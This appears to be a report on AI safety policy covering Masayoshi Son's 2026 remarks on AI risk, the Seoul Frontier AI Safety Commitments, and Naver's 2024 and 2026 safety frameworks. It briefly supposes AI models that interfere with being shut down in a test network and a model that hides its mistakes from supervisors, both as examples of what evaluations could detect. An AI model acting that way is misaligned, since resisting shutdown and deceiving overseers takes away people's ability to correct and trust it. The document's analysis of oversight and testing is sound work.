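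Son also said, "We don't have any more luxury of having human fight against human." He wanted countries to build trust so they could control the threat together. Constantin takes the quotation from Bloomberg, which called the warning uncharacteristic.

In the rest of the speech, Son made more familiar predictions. 卜 (2026) reports in *一向力挺AI的孙正义突然警告* that he expects AI's abilities to keep growing exponentially. He said the technology behind chatbots now also browses the web and writes code, and that in 2027 it will enter a third stage, helping robots and other devices act in the physical world. He also repeated his forecast that AI and machines that learn will make up at least 20 percent of world GDP by 2040, a share he put at $46 trillion. That implies a world economy of $230 trillion, roughly twice today's. He added, "This is only the beginning," and did not propose delaying any of these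 developments.

### Whether the warning contradicts the kind superintelligence

The warning is about misuse, a risk Son has acknowledged since 2017. It is still hard to reconcile with what he told President Lee, because if people would be like pets to such a machine, a terrorist could not direct it.

Son could answer that ASI will be obedient. In *CEO Message* (Son, 2026), part of SoftBank's annual report, he describes AI agents as working day and night on "the goals we give them", but a system like that would also serve a bad master. He could also say that the people who train ASI will determine whether it is kind or cruel, which is closer to his talk of humanity nurturing AI. Either answer would give up the idea that compassion comes with intelligence. It would leave him with the more modest claim that ASI will be kind if the right people build it, and most safety researchers would agree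 that the builders matter.

Son's warning also complicates his argument that ASI would protect people from anyone with nuclear weapons, because in the scenario he described in Kyoto, the dangerous person has the ASI. Other countries might be safe if they had ASI too, but then each government would have a reason to race ahead of the others. Son's appeal for trust between countries makes sense as a response to that problem.

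Son's attitude to controlling AI seems to have changed more than his view of ASI's character. In December 2025 he urged Lee to move beyond trying to control, educate or regulate AI, and in Kyoto he asked governments to work together to control a threat from it. The contrast is a little weaker than it looks, because journalists paraphrased him both times and restraining people who would misuse AI differs from restraining AI itself.

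The only danger Son named was AI falling into the wrong hands, which is too little to credit him with a warning about loss of control. His words do leave some room for that reading, because the sentence about humans fighting humans could mean that people need to stand together against something that isn't human. 卜's paraphrase supports this reading, since in it Son describes powerful models as a much more serious threat than conflict among people. But IT之家 (2026), in *软银集团孙正义罕见发出AI安全警告*, reports him saying only that the threat is far greater than before.

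Rivalry between states also makes loss of control more likely. A government that fears coming second may accept a model after a week of testing instead of insisting on six months. That would be a good reason for the trust Son wants, but he doesn't give it in any of these accounts.

### The Blackstone interview

On 13 October the website nextbigwhat published *Masayoshi Son: AI's 'superhuman effort' will dwarf past tech revolutions* (2026), a summary of Son's interview with Christine Anderson on a podcast of Blackstone, the American investment firm. It presents Son as favouring faster AI development, though "accelerate" is the summary's word. In 华尔街见闻's much fuller Chinese account, *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈* (2026), Son opposes slowing down and says people should go all out with good intentions. The fuller account also shows that the summary credits Son with predictions about health care and education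 that came from Blackstone's chairman, Stephen Schwarzman.

Neither account gives a recording date for the interview. Son says he is 69, so it took place after his birthday on 11 August 2026. Anderson asks about OpenAI's view that the industry has not solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed. Her question suggests a date of mid-September or later, when OpenAI's head was calling for a slowdown. The interview shows what else Son was saying in the same two months or so, but it can't show that he changed his mind between the interview and Kyoto, because he could have recorded it before or after Kyoto.

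Son told Anderson that he did not favour slowing down, because he saw progress in the technology as the solution to such problems. He compared AI with cars. Society lets people drive, but bans drink-driving and requires drivers to stop at red lights and keep to one side of the road. He wanted similar rules against cyberattacks, and technology to defend against them. He also said that people must teach AI agents what is wrong and guard against those that misbehave. He wanted agents to have a good heart and make people happier, as well as be powerful.

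This goes further than the Kyoto speech in one respect. Son recognises a mild form of the control problem, since an agent that misbehaves is dangerous even in the right hands. He also treats good behaviour as something people must teach, whereas in 2025 he wrote as if AI would be too intelligent to be cruel. But when Anderson pointed out that developers don't yet know how to align AI reliably, Son replied that they must create good agents, which only restates the problem.

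The comparison with cars has merit. Driving became much safer even as cars became faster and more common, thanks to seat belts and better brakes as well as laws. Progress in AI can also improve safety, since a capable model can find security flaws before criminals do, and researchers need advanced models to study how such models fail. However, society could learn from car crashes because each one killed few people and left everyone else free to improve the rules. A first AI accident that killed millions, or left AI beyond correction, would not allow such learning. Traffic law also relies on police who can stop a driver, and nobody can promise that anyone could stop the AI Son told Anderson to expect, which would be a thousand times smarter than people.

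Son's case against slowing down therefore depends on safety methods improving at least as fast as the systems they have to control. A delay mainly postpones cures and other benefits if safety methods keep up, but full speed widens the gap if they fall behind. Son assumes that they will keep up but gives no evidence, and OpenAI, the developer in which he has invested most, had just said that they were not keeping up.

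### Why Son gave the warning

Son may have changed his mind. In December he told a president that control was beside the point, and by October he was asking governments for control. But his forecasts are the same, he opposes a slowdown, and he has long worried about misuse. SoftBank paid OpenAI $10 billion three days before the speech, but that is poor evidence either way because the group had committed itself in February. A large new investment without safety conditions would be evidence against a change of mind. Son could settle the question by telling his shareholders that he no longer expects ASI to be kind by nature.

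Recent events may have worried Son. Bloomberg reported his remarks in the context of several months of security breaches involving AI models, and he brought up cyberattacks and misbehaving agents himself in the Blackstone interview. This is a plausible explanation for the timing, but journalists, not Son, made the link to particular incidents. The explanation would be stronger if a full transcript showed him naming one, or if SoftBank placed new limits on how its own companies use AI agents.

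The occasion probably also shaped what he said. An appeal for trust between countries suits a stage full of government officials, and the United States and China had planned talks on AI safety for September, according to AsiaAI.FYI. But Kratsios was there to promote faster science, and Son could have politely praised the plan without mentioning danger. If Son repeats the warning to investors or customers with no officials present, diplomacy will look like a small part of the explanation.

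Commercial interest is the hardest motive to assess, because it could explain almost anything Son says. Optimism helps SoftBank sell bonds. A warning can also help, since it implies that the product will be powerful, and talk of AI falling into the wrong hands favours companies that governments already trust, such as OpenAI. But events in September had just shown that fear about AI could hurt SoftBank's shares, so the safest course for a man thinking only of money was to say nothing. Son had also been predicting machines smarter than people since at least 2017, seven years before SoftBank first invested in OpenAI, so the investment largely followed from his belief.

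SoftBank's financial interest explains Son's refusal to slow down better than it explains his warning. Trust between countries and rules for good behaviour would cost SoftBank little, while a slowdown could reduce the value of most of what it owns. Son may sincerely think a slowdown would be a mistake, but it would also make his billions of dollars in debt harder to repay.

Recent incidents probably made an old worry about misuse more pressing, and an international forum was a natural place to voice it. A better test of how seriously Son takes the danger would be his response to a rule that costs SoftBank money, such as a requirement that OpenAI hold back a profitable model until outside experts have tested it. With SoftBank owning about 13 percent of OpenAI, Son could publicly support such a rule.

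## The Seoul commitments signed by Naver and Samsung

Naver, Samsung and OpenAI all agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. The companies promised to hold back any model that they could not make safe enough, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, nine months later. Naver published its framework in June 2024. Samsung published its own in February 2025, but it is about AI in consumer electronics and sets no limit on severe risk.

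### What the companies promised

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in AGORA's archive of AI policies, reproduces all eight numbered clauses of the text. Under clause I, a company assesses the risks of its models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers what each model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. Early assessment is especially useful against loss of control, because a system could do damage inside the company before anyone decides to release it.

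Under clause II, the company sets thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it. It must explain how it chose them, give specific examples and monitor how close its models are to crossing them. Outsiders should also be able to tell what counts as crossing a threshold. A rule that a model must not be "unreasonably dangerous" would be too vague, whereas a rule against releasing a model that doubles a biology student's chance of making a particular virus in a controlled trial would be specific enough.

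Each company sets these thresholds itself, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, which for Naver and Samsung is Korea's. The text mentions misuse but does not define severe risk or name biological weapons, mass death or loss of control. A company could therefore leave out the dangers that most worry safety researchers and still argue that it had followed the wording.

Clause III covers safeguards, such as changing a model's behaviour or protecting its unreleased weights (the file of parameters) from theft. It has no separate rule for open-weight models.

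The strongest promise is in clause IV. Companies may continue to develop and deploy a model only if they judge that the risk left after safeguards is below the threshold. In the extreme, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Suppose a company has decided that none of its models may guide a novice through making nerve gas, and a test shows that its new model can. The company could train the model to refuse such requests and then hire chemists to try to get round the refusals. If the chemists succeeded and the company had no better safeguard, it would have to withhold the model. But the company chooses the test and the chemists, and judges the result.

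Clauses V and VI require companies to keep investing in these methods and to give named people the responsibility and resources to apply them. Clause VII requires them to publish how they are carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share the withheld details with trusted actors such as their home governments. Clause VIII requires them to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risk, so a company can comply by stating that no outsider does.

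The frameworks were due by the summit in France, which opened on 10 February 2025. The promises are all voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them or missing the deadline. Companies may also change their approach if they publish their reasons. In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

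The experience of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, supports Bengio's point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework and removed them from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model exceeds the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability. Under the Seoul commitments, xAI risked nothing worse than bad publicity. California has since passed a law that fines large frontier developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, although it is unclear what counts as a violation.

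The commitments apply only to frontier models, so the promise to stop has probably never applied to anything Naver or Samsung has built. Only the promise to publish a framework required them to act soon.

### The signatories, none of them Japanese

Sixteen organisations agreed to the commitments in May 2024:

- **United States:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
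- **South Korea:** Naver and Samsung Electronics
- **United Arab Emirates:** G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute
- **Canada:** Cohere
- **China:** Zhipu AI
- **France:** Mistral AI

Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit. According to MLex (2025), they were Nvidia and Magic from the United States and MiniMax and 01.ai from China.

No Japanese company is on either list. SoftBank did not sign, although Son told shareholders a month after the Seoul summit to expect ASI in about ten years. The official announcement does not explain why no Japanese companies signed, and none appears to have given a reason.

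Japan's prime minister joined ten other leaders at the summit in a declaration, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs translated into Japanese as *安全、革新的で包摂的なＡＩのためのソウル宣言* (2024). The leaders promised to keep supporting the code of conduct from the Hiroshima Process, which Japan had started in 2023 as chair of the G7 group of rich democracies. They only "took note" of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Japanese companies may not have signed the commitments because they thought the code their own government had promoted was enough. Korea's role as a host probably mattered too, since Korean officials had good reason to want Korean companies among the signatories. The lack of a Japanese frontier model is a weaker explanation, because Naver and Samsung had none either.

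### What the heads of Naver and Samsung said

The official announcement includes statements from 13 of the 16 signatories, but none from Naver, Samsung or Mistral. Leaders of Naver and Samsung did speak at the summit's opening session on 21 May, which the Korean president and British prime minister chaired by video.

Lee Hae-jin, Naver's founder and then its global investment officer, worried about chatbots' influence on what people believe. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Lee Hae-jin "AI Safety Guidelines to be Released in June"*, he pointed out that a search engine offers a choice of results while a chatbot gives a single answer. He thought this would especially affect children and teenagers. He quoted the line from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* about controlling the past by controlling the present, and argued that if very few AI systems dominated, people would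 take their whole view of history and culture from them.

His remedy was more AI models, each built with an understanding of its own region. He said Naver would help other countries get sovereign AI and would publish its safety framework the following month.

Having more models is a reasonable answer to the problem Lee Hae-jin described. A Korean child who asks an American chatbot about the islands that Korea calls Dokdo and Japan calls Takeshima may get an answer that few Korean teachers would give, and a second model would at least show that people disagree. Lee's remedy also suits Naver, which sells AI to customers who don't want to depend on American companies. But more models don't help against extreme misuse. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model that will provide it, so every additional developer has to be careful.

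Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, came closer to the subject of the commitments. In a speech that *Samsung to prioritize safe and inclusive AI, says Lee Jae-yong* quotes in English, he said that "minimizing the misuse and maximizing the benefits of AI" had to be discussed worldwide as innovation progresses. He did not specify the misuse, which could be anything from deepfakes to weapons. In The Asia Business Daily's longer account, *JY Attending AI Seoul Summit*, he spoke mostly about access and cooperation. He wanted to narrow the technological gaps between and within countries, and he mentioned Samsung's training for young people and its low-power chips, which make AI services cheaper to run.

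In these accounts, neither man mentioned mass death, loss of control or the promise to stop developing a dangerous model. This is only weak evidence that they dismissed such risks. The first summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, was about safety, but the organisers of the Seoul summit had added innovation and inclusion. Both speeches closely fit that broader programme, and a company leader is unlikely to discuss test thresholds in a short address to heads of government. The speeches show what the two men chose to emphasise on the day their companies accepted the commitments.

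### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

The next day, a different group of companies made a broader promise, the Seoul AI Business Pledge, at a side event called the Global AI Forum. The Korea Times (2024) lists 14 signatories. Six were Korean: Samsung Electronics, Naver, Kakao, LG AI Research and the telecoms companies SK Telecom and KT. The others were Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Cisco joined that August, according to "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), which has the full text. No Japanese company signed this pledge either.

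The pledge has three parts, on responsible development, innovation and fair access. The first part overlaps with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Companies promise to identify risks, use the results of their own safety tests when developing models, and "monitor and respond to AI safety incidents". The promise on incidents is a useful addition because the commitments have no equivalent clause. The companies also promise to work on ways of marking AI-made content "where appropriate".

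The other two parts have little to do with severe risk. The companies promise to keep investing in advanced models, help small firms and start-ups, train specialists, and offer AI services to socially disadvantaged people. Unlike the commitments, the business pledge could not require a company to abandon a model, because it has no risk thresholds, no rule for stopping, and no requirement to publish a framework.

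Eight companies, including Naver and Samsung, signed both the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the business pledge, so the two are easy to confuse. LG AI Research and Kakao signed only the business pledge. Its signatories recognise the Commitments as one of several international initiatives and say they will work "in line with" them. That is much looser than accepting the Commitments' clauses, so LG and Kakao did not promise to set thresholds.

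### Samsung's framework

Samsung seems to confuse the two promises on its *AI Ethics* page, last updated on 26 June 2026. It says it joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge in May 2024 and fulfilled it at the Paris summit in February 2025 by steps that included announcing its AI Safety Framework. But the duty to publish a framework came from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the page does not mention. Whoever wrote the page may not have known the difference. Samsung may also prefer the less demanding pledge, but there is no direct evidence of that.

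Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is a five-page document about on-device AI, which runs on a product such as a phone or television instead of in a data centre. Its main procedure is a cycle of tests. Staff decide which threats to look for, then choose public benchmarks and other models for comparison. They attack the model by hand and with automated tools, in an environment separate from Samsung's working systems. The developers receive the results, consider remedies such as retraining, and submit the model for another assessment.

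The table compares this framework with the eight clauses.

| Clause | What Samsung's framework contains | Meets the clause? |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | Tests for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability; simulated attacks | Partly |
| II. Set thresholds | Nothing | No |
| III. Plan safeguards | Retraining the model or choosing a safer one; secure handling of data | Partly |
| IV. Stop if safeguards fail | A second assessment after repairs, with no condition for stopping | No |
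| V. Improve the methods | Updates when laws and regulations change | Barely |
| VI. Assign responsibility | An AI Strategy Team that runs the process with other departments | Mostly |
| VII. Be transparent | A public description of the process, without test results | Partly |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | Nothing | No |

Samsung's closest equivalent to clause IV is the option of "selecting a more safe model to deploy". A team that chose this option would in effect withhold the first model, but the framework does not require this. If testers found that a model gave usable advice on making a poison, they would report the problem and the developers would try to fix it. The framework does not specify how dangerous the advice would have to be, or how many fixes would have to fail, before Samsung cancelled the release.

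Comparing Samsung's model with others does not solve this problem, because the model could be no worse than its rivals and still be dangerous. Stelling and colleagues criticise several other companies for measuring risk against competitors, because standards could then fall across the industry.

Samsung has people who could stop a dangerous model, but it has not published what would make them do so. According to its ethics page, an AI Governance Council, which includes research and compliance staff, oversees development and refers important issues to a committee chaired by the chief executive. Samsung also assesses its generative AI for "dangerous information", which might include instructions for making weapons.

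Samsung could reasonably argue that it has no models that need thresholds. The commitments cover only frontier models, and a model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to help anyone cause mass death. Detailed rules on biological weapons would also be excessive for AI in home appliances.

Samsung agreed to publish a framework focused on severe risks, and it could have written a short one stating that it had no frontier model and promising to set thresholds before training one. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a page where the American research group METR tracks such documents, includes a sample framework for companies that have not reached the frontier. Naver had no frontier model in 2024 either, yet it published a framework that covers severe risks. Samsung may also build larger models eventually, given the large computing centre it plans.

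### Which signatories kept the promise

Three groups have checked what the signatories published. The Midas Project, an American watchdog, graded the original 16 just after the deadline and reported that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise (The Midas Project, 2025). Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-minus. The Midas Project's announcement of the results names Meta, xAI and Mistral among the ten but does not give the grades of Naver or Samsung.

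METR has tracked the frameworks for longer. In March 2025 it mentioned Samsung only in a footnote, which said that Samsung and IBM had published "similar documents" in response to the Seoul commitments (METR, 2025). By December 2025 METR had sorted the 20 signatories in its tracker as follows.

| Outcome | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
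| Published a different kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
| Published no framework | 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Whether Samsung broke its promise depends on how strictly one reads the word "framework". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) uses a stricter count and reports that eight of the 20 signatories failed to publish one. METR lists only six with no framework, so the other two are almost certainly IBM and Samsung. The stricter count is fairer, since the companies promised a framework "focused on severe risks" and Samsung's document isn't one. Still, Samsung published how it tests its AI, which is more than Mistral or Zhipu had done.

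In the third check, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored each of the 12 full frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria. They based the criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| Median of the 12 | 18% |
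| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

Naver came second to last. It scored 18 percent for governance, close to the median of 20, but only 7 percent for identifying risks, 7 percent for analysing them and 8 percent for reducing them. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Even a company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored only 54 percent. The researchers also judged only what the frameworks contain, so the scores don't measure whether a company keeps its promises or takes precautions it hasn't written down.

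The scoring involved judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. But the researchers published their reasons for every score, so anyone, including Naver, can check them. They assessed the framework Naver published in June 2024, which the company did not revise until July 2026.

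## Naver's safety framework of 2024 and its 2026 revision

In the first version of its safety framework, dated 17 June 2024, Naver planned to check the most capable AI every three months for signs that people could lose control of it, and ruled out releasing certain dangerous systems. The second version, dated 7 July 2026, is about the harm that Naver's own services could do to users and the public. It has no loss-of-control category, no rule requiring a new evaluation after a jump in capability, and no "do not deploy" rule. Naver's reasons for the change justify paying more attention to services, but they do not explain these omissions.

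### Loss of control in the 2024 framework

Naver now calls the first version of its AI safety framework ASF Beta. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* describes it as South Korea's first attempt to design one. ASF Beta has one procedure for loss of control and another for misuse.

The English edition, NAVER (2024), defines loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". An AI system could do a lot of damage without meeting this definition, for example by switching off the monitoring software in one of Naver's data centres. The Korean edition, NAVER (2024), defines it more plainly as a grave risk that people will be unable to influence AI systems in future, and adds the English phrase in parentheses.

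The two editions also differ in tone. In English, Naver writes that it takes the risk seriously. In Korean, it writes that the risk does not grow steadily as AI performance improves, but that some people think advanced AI could create it, and that these public worries make regular checks necessary. The English edition omits the remark about steady growth. Naver therefore sounds more sceptical in Korean, where it responds to other people's fear without quite sharing it.

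The Korean remark does help to explain the procedure. If the danger is absent up to some unknown level of capability and then appears, the sensible course is to keep checking. Naver planned to do so as follows:

1. Naver sorts AI systems into "hyperscale" (very large), "frontier" (the most capable that exist or will exist soon) and "future" AI.
2. Frontier systems get an evaluation every three months.
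3. If a system's capability has grown sixfold, Naver evaluates it without waiting for the three months to end.
4. Naver can use training compute to estimate the growth, because larger models are usually more capable.
5. Naver will decide how often to evaluate future AI once its abilities are clearer.

The quarterly evaluation will nearly always come before the sixfold increase. If a developer's training compute quadruples every year, it takes ln 6 / ln 4 ≈ 1.3 years to grow sixfold, which is long enough for five quarterly evaluations. Compute growing at a steady rate would have to increase 6⁴ times, or almost 1,300-fold, a year to set off the trigger within three months. So the trigger matters mainly when a developer replaces a model with a much larger one. It can also miss a dangerous improvement that comes from better training methods, which is a good reason to have the quarterly check.

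The framework is less clear about which models Naver meant to evaluate. Naver probably meant its own most capable model, since it has no access to its rivals' unreleased systems. But the English edition gives the evaluation cycle for hyperscale systems as "non-existent", and Naver calls its own Korean language model hyperscale elsewhere in the document. Naver's models have also been well behind the leaders, so read literally, the quarterly evaluations would cover OpenAI's best model and none of Naver's. That wording would allow Naver to skip the evaluations altogether.

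The larger gap is that ASF Beta mostly specifies when to evaluate a model, but not which test to use, what result would be worrying, or what to do after such a result. Evaluators could, for example, put a model in a simulated computer network, tell it that its operators are about to shut it down, and count how often it interferes. Naver could then promise to halt development if the model interfered in more than, say, one trial in a thousand.

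### Misuse in the 2024 framework

Naver's main example of misuse is developing biochemical weapons, but the company also counts any other use contrary to a system's original purpose. It sorts AI systems by purpose and by how much they need safeguards.

| Purpose | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General | Release the system and monitor it | Withhold it until further safeguards are in place |
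| Special | Release it only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

Naver would class an AI system for designing medicines as special-purpose, because a model that can predict which molecules are poisonous can help someone who wants a poison. It would offer the system only to qualified chemists, or to nobody if the system needed strong safeguards. A general chatbot may be able to provide some of the same information. Naver would delay the chatbot's release until it had blocked that information well enough, perhaps by training the chatbot to refuse certain questions.

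The "do not deploy" cell is less strict than it looks. Naver writes that cases in this cell may exist "in theory". The rule also covers only release, whereas the Seoul commitments include a promise to stop developing a model if necessary. Naver's press release describes the rule differently, saying that systems that need extensive safeguards stay unreleased, whatever their purpose, until Naver has reduced the risk. Under that description, the cell would be another delay on release. Neither document specifies how likely or serious a harm must be before the need for safeguards counts as "high".

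The sixfold trigger applies only to loss of control, and in the Korean edition Naver treats misuse as a danger that doesn't depend on how advanced the AI is. This seems a mistake, because a model that gives better scientific advice can also give better advice about weapons. A big jump in capability is therefore at least as good a reason to repeat the misuse tests as to repeat the loss-of-control tests. Naver would presumably run some misuse tests before release anyway, because its misuse procedure covers a system's whole life.

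The safety work that Naver cites in ASF Beta mostly concerns milder problems. Naver applied three Korean datasets about bias and sensitive social questions to its HyperCLOVA X models. In April 2024 it also held a contest in which participants tried to get harmful answers from language models in seven areas. These included cyberattacks and illegal content but not loss of control.

Naver's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, also focused on milder problems. The press release mentions human disempowerment in its subtitle, but her statement in it is about culture. She said Naver's experience with a Korean model had proved that local understanding affects AI's safety as well as its performance, and that she wanted an AI ecosystem in which regional cultures "coexist securely". Later that year Naver presented the framework at the United Nations, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shares AI Safety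 Policy Cases at the UN*.

### Why Naver rewrote the framework

NAVER (2026) gives three reasons for the revision. One is that Naver is building AI into existing services, such as search and shopping, and the same model can be harmless in one service and dangerous in another. For example, an invented fact about a medicine could kill someone, while one about tomorrow's weather would usually do little harm.

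Another reason is that a single service now often uses several models, some from other companies. Models that passed their tests individually can still fail when they are combined. For example, a small model might summarise a user's request and leave out the detail that would have made a larger model refuse it.

The last reason is Korea's AI Basic Act, which came into force on 22 January 2026. Naver writes that it wants to keep pace with policy at home and abroad.

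Song Dae-seop, who leads AI safety policy at Naver, presented the new version at a forum in Seoul on 8 July. He said the challenge had expanded from making one model safe to designing and running services that combine several models for tens of millions of people (Lee, 2026, *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*). A Korean report of the same remark also uses a word for expansion (박, 2026, *이용자 보호로 개념 확장…네이버, 'AI 안전성 체계 2.0' 공개*), which suggests that making each model safe is still part of the task.

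### How ASF 2.0 works

ASF 2.0 starts with three groups that could be harmed: users, other members of society and the "AI service ecosystem", which presumably includes the shops and publishers that depend on Naver's platform. For each group, Naver wants to protect lives and physical safety, protect economic value, and prevent unjust discrimination. Combining the three groups with these three values gives nine kinds of risk.

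Naver gives no examples of the nine combinations, but a shopping agent could illustrate several. It might recommend a heater that catches fire, buy the wrong item, or show worse offers to older customers. It might also favour large sellers, taking business from small ones. Other combinations are harder to imagine. For example, an ecosystem has no physical safety of its own, unless Naver means the safety of the people who work in it.

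Naver then rates the service:

| Kind of service | Rating | What Naver does |
|---|---|---|
| Special domain, high impact | High risk | Assesses the impact before launch and keeps evaluating afterwards |
| Special domain, low impact | Notable risk | Sets up suitable safeguards in advance |
| General domain, broad use | Notable risk | Sets up suitable safeguards in advance |
| General domain, narrow use | Low risk | Sets up safeguards, then responds to problems after launch |

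The special domain covers the areas that the AI Basic Act classes as high-impact, where AI can seriously affect life, safety or rights. For everything else, Naver treats broad use as a sign of high impact. That makes sense for bad financial advice, which does more harm if more people receive it, but less sense for weapons, since a single user could cause serious harm with the AI's help.

A safety evaluation checks whether the service works as intended and whether it produces harmful or inaccurate output. Naver then decides whether the service meets its standards. ASF 2.0 has no rule for a service that fails, whereas the 2024 framework explicitly required the company to wait. Naver would probably still repair or cancel such a service.

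Naver also promises to warn users about AI-made content that they could mistake for real, and to give them ways to report problems.

Naver applies all this to each service through a company-wide process called CHEC 2.0, which grew out of an ethics consultation it introduced in 2022. The team that builds a service works with Naver's safety staff from the planning stage until after launch, and any new risk they find is added to the list for future services. Lee reports that Naver used the process on AI Tab, a feature launched in June 2026.

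### Who makes the decisions

In 2024, Naver's safety work began at the Future AI Center, where different departments discussed risks. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon* reports that the centre had about 100 members under Ha Jung-woo, who oversaw Naver's AI strategy. The centre's job was both to advance AI technology and to make it safer, so its staff could end up arguing for and against the same release. A risk management working group decided which of their concerns to take to the board.

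In March 2026 Naver created an AI Safety Center under its chief corporate responsibility officer. The teams that develop models and run services follow the centre's guidance, and Naver writes that the centre remains independent of them. This is a clear improvement, because the people who check a product no longer work in the same department as the people who lead its development.

In both versions, the board's risk management committee makes the final decision. ASF 2.0 doesn't specify which decisions must go to the committee. If the head of a service and the AI Safety Center disagreed about a launch, the outcome could depend on whether anyone referred the dispute to the committee. A rule that the board must approve every service with a high-risk rating would remove that doubt.

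### The two versions compared

| | ASF Beta (2024) | ASF 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | AI systems, especially models | Services, including those that combine models |
| Loss of control | "Severe disempowerment of the human species" | No category |
| Misuse | Biochemical weapons and use against a system's purpose | Part of nine kinds of service risk, with no mention of weapons |
| Everyday errors and unfairness | Little beyond tests for bias and harmful answers | A central concern |
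| Reason to evaluate | Three months have passed, or capability has grown sixfold | Naver is planning, launching or running a service |
| Strictest response | Do not deploy | Impact assessment before launch, then continuing evaluations |
| Safety body | Future AI Center | AI Safety Center |
| Final decision | Board | Board |

Naver writes that it built the new list of risks on the misuse risks in ASF Beta. It does not say the same about loss of control, a term that does not appear in ASF 2.0. The framework still covers models, since the AI Safety Center is supposed to manage safety "from the model to the service". The center's staff could therefore continue to test models for signs of dangerous independence, but the framework no longer requires them to.

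Naver also changed its list of outside partners. In ASF Beta, it hoped to work closely with the Frontier Model Forum, through which leading AI developers share safety research. ASF 2.0 instead mentions Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association and the UN Global Compact, a network for responsible business. Both versions include Korea's AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests models.

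### A health service under both versions

Suppose Naver trains a model with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, seven times as many as its predecessor used. It builds the model into a service that reads people's symptoms and test results and advises them whether to see a doctor.

Under ASF Beta, a sevenfold increase exceeds the sixfold trigger, so Naver evaluates the model for loss of control at once, assuming it counts as frontier AI. ASF Beta does not determine what happens if the evaluators find that the model sometimes hides its mistakes from the people supervising it. The evaluators would report to the Future AI Center, and the working group might take the problem to the board.

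Naver then considers misuse. Health advice for the public seems to be a general purpose, so the company must prevent the service from helping people produce toxins, for instance. If testers can still get such help, Naver withholds the service until it has better safeguards. But if Naver classifies medicine as a special purpose, the same test result puts the service in the "do not deploy" cell. The outcome therefore depends on a classification for which Naver gives only one clear example.

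Under ASF 2.0, Naver's staff ask how the service could harm people, regardless of the sevenfold increase. It might tell someone with a heart attack to rest, send healthy people for expensive scans, or give less accurate advice to women because most of its training examples came from men. Lives can depend on the service, so it probably belongs in the special domain with a high impact. Naver assesses it before launch, adds safeguards such as an instruction to call an ambulance for chest pain, and keeps checking its answers afterwards.

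ASF 2.0 deals better than ASF Beta with the kind of mistake most likely to kill a user, such as bad advice about a heart attack. Such advice is neither misuse nor the disempowerment of humanity, so under ASF Beta, Naver might have caught it only through general monitoring after release. However, ASF 2.0 does not require anyone to find out what else the larger model can do.

For example, if Naver put the same model into a tool that writes titles for shop listings, the tool would get the lowest rating because it has a narrow, general use. The model would still have the same knowledge of toxins, and a determined user might get past the tool's restrictions to reach it. Engineers could also create a risk of losing control of the model before there is any service to rate, if they let it run experiments on Naver's own computers.

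### Results and progress reports

At one evaluation every three months, Naver would have completed eight between June 2024 and the publication of ASF 2.0. Neither version of the framework includes any results, and ASF Beta includes no commitment to publish them, so outsiders cannot tell from these documents whether Naver found any problems or even carried out the evaluations. Even a one-page summary with the model's name, the tests and the findings would help.

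Naver issued an AI Safety Progress Report in September 2026 with examples of ASF 2.0 in use, according to 정 (2026) in *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개*. The work involved 110 separate risks and 10,000 checks, according to 이데일리's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026).

This is a substantial amount of testing, but the totals mean little without the results. Spread evenly, 10,000 checks come to about 91 for each risk. If a service passed all 91, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. For a service with ten million users, that could mean hundreds of thousands of bad answers. Naver may have concentrated its checks on the most serious risks, which would be better than spreading them evenly.

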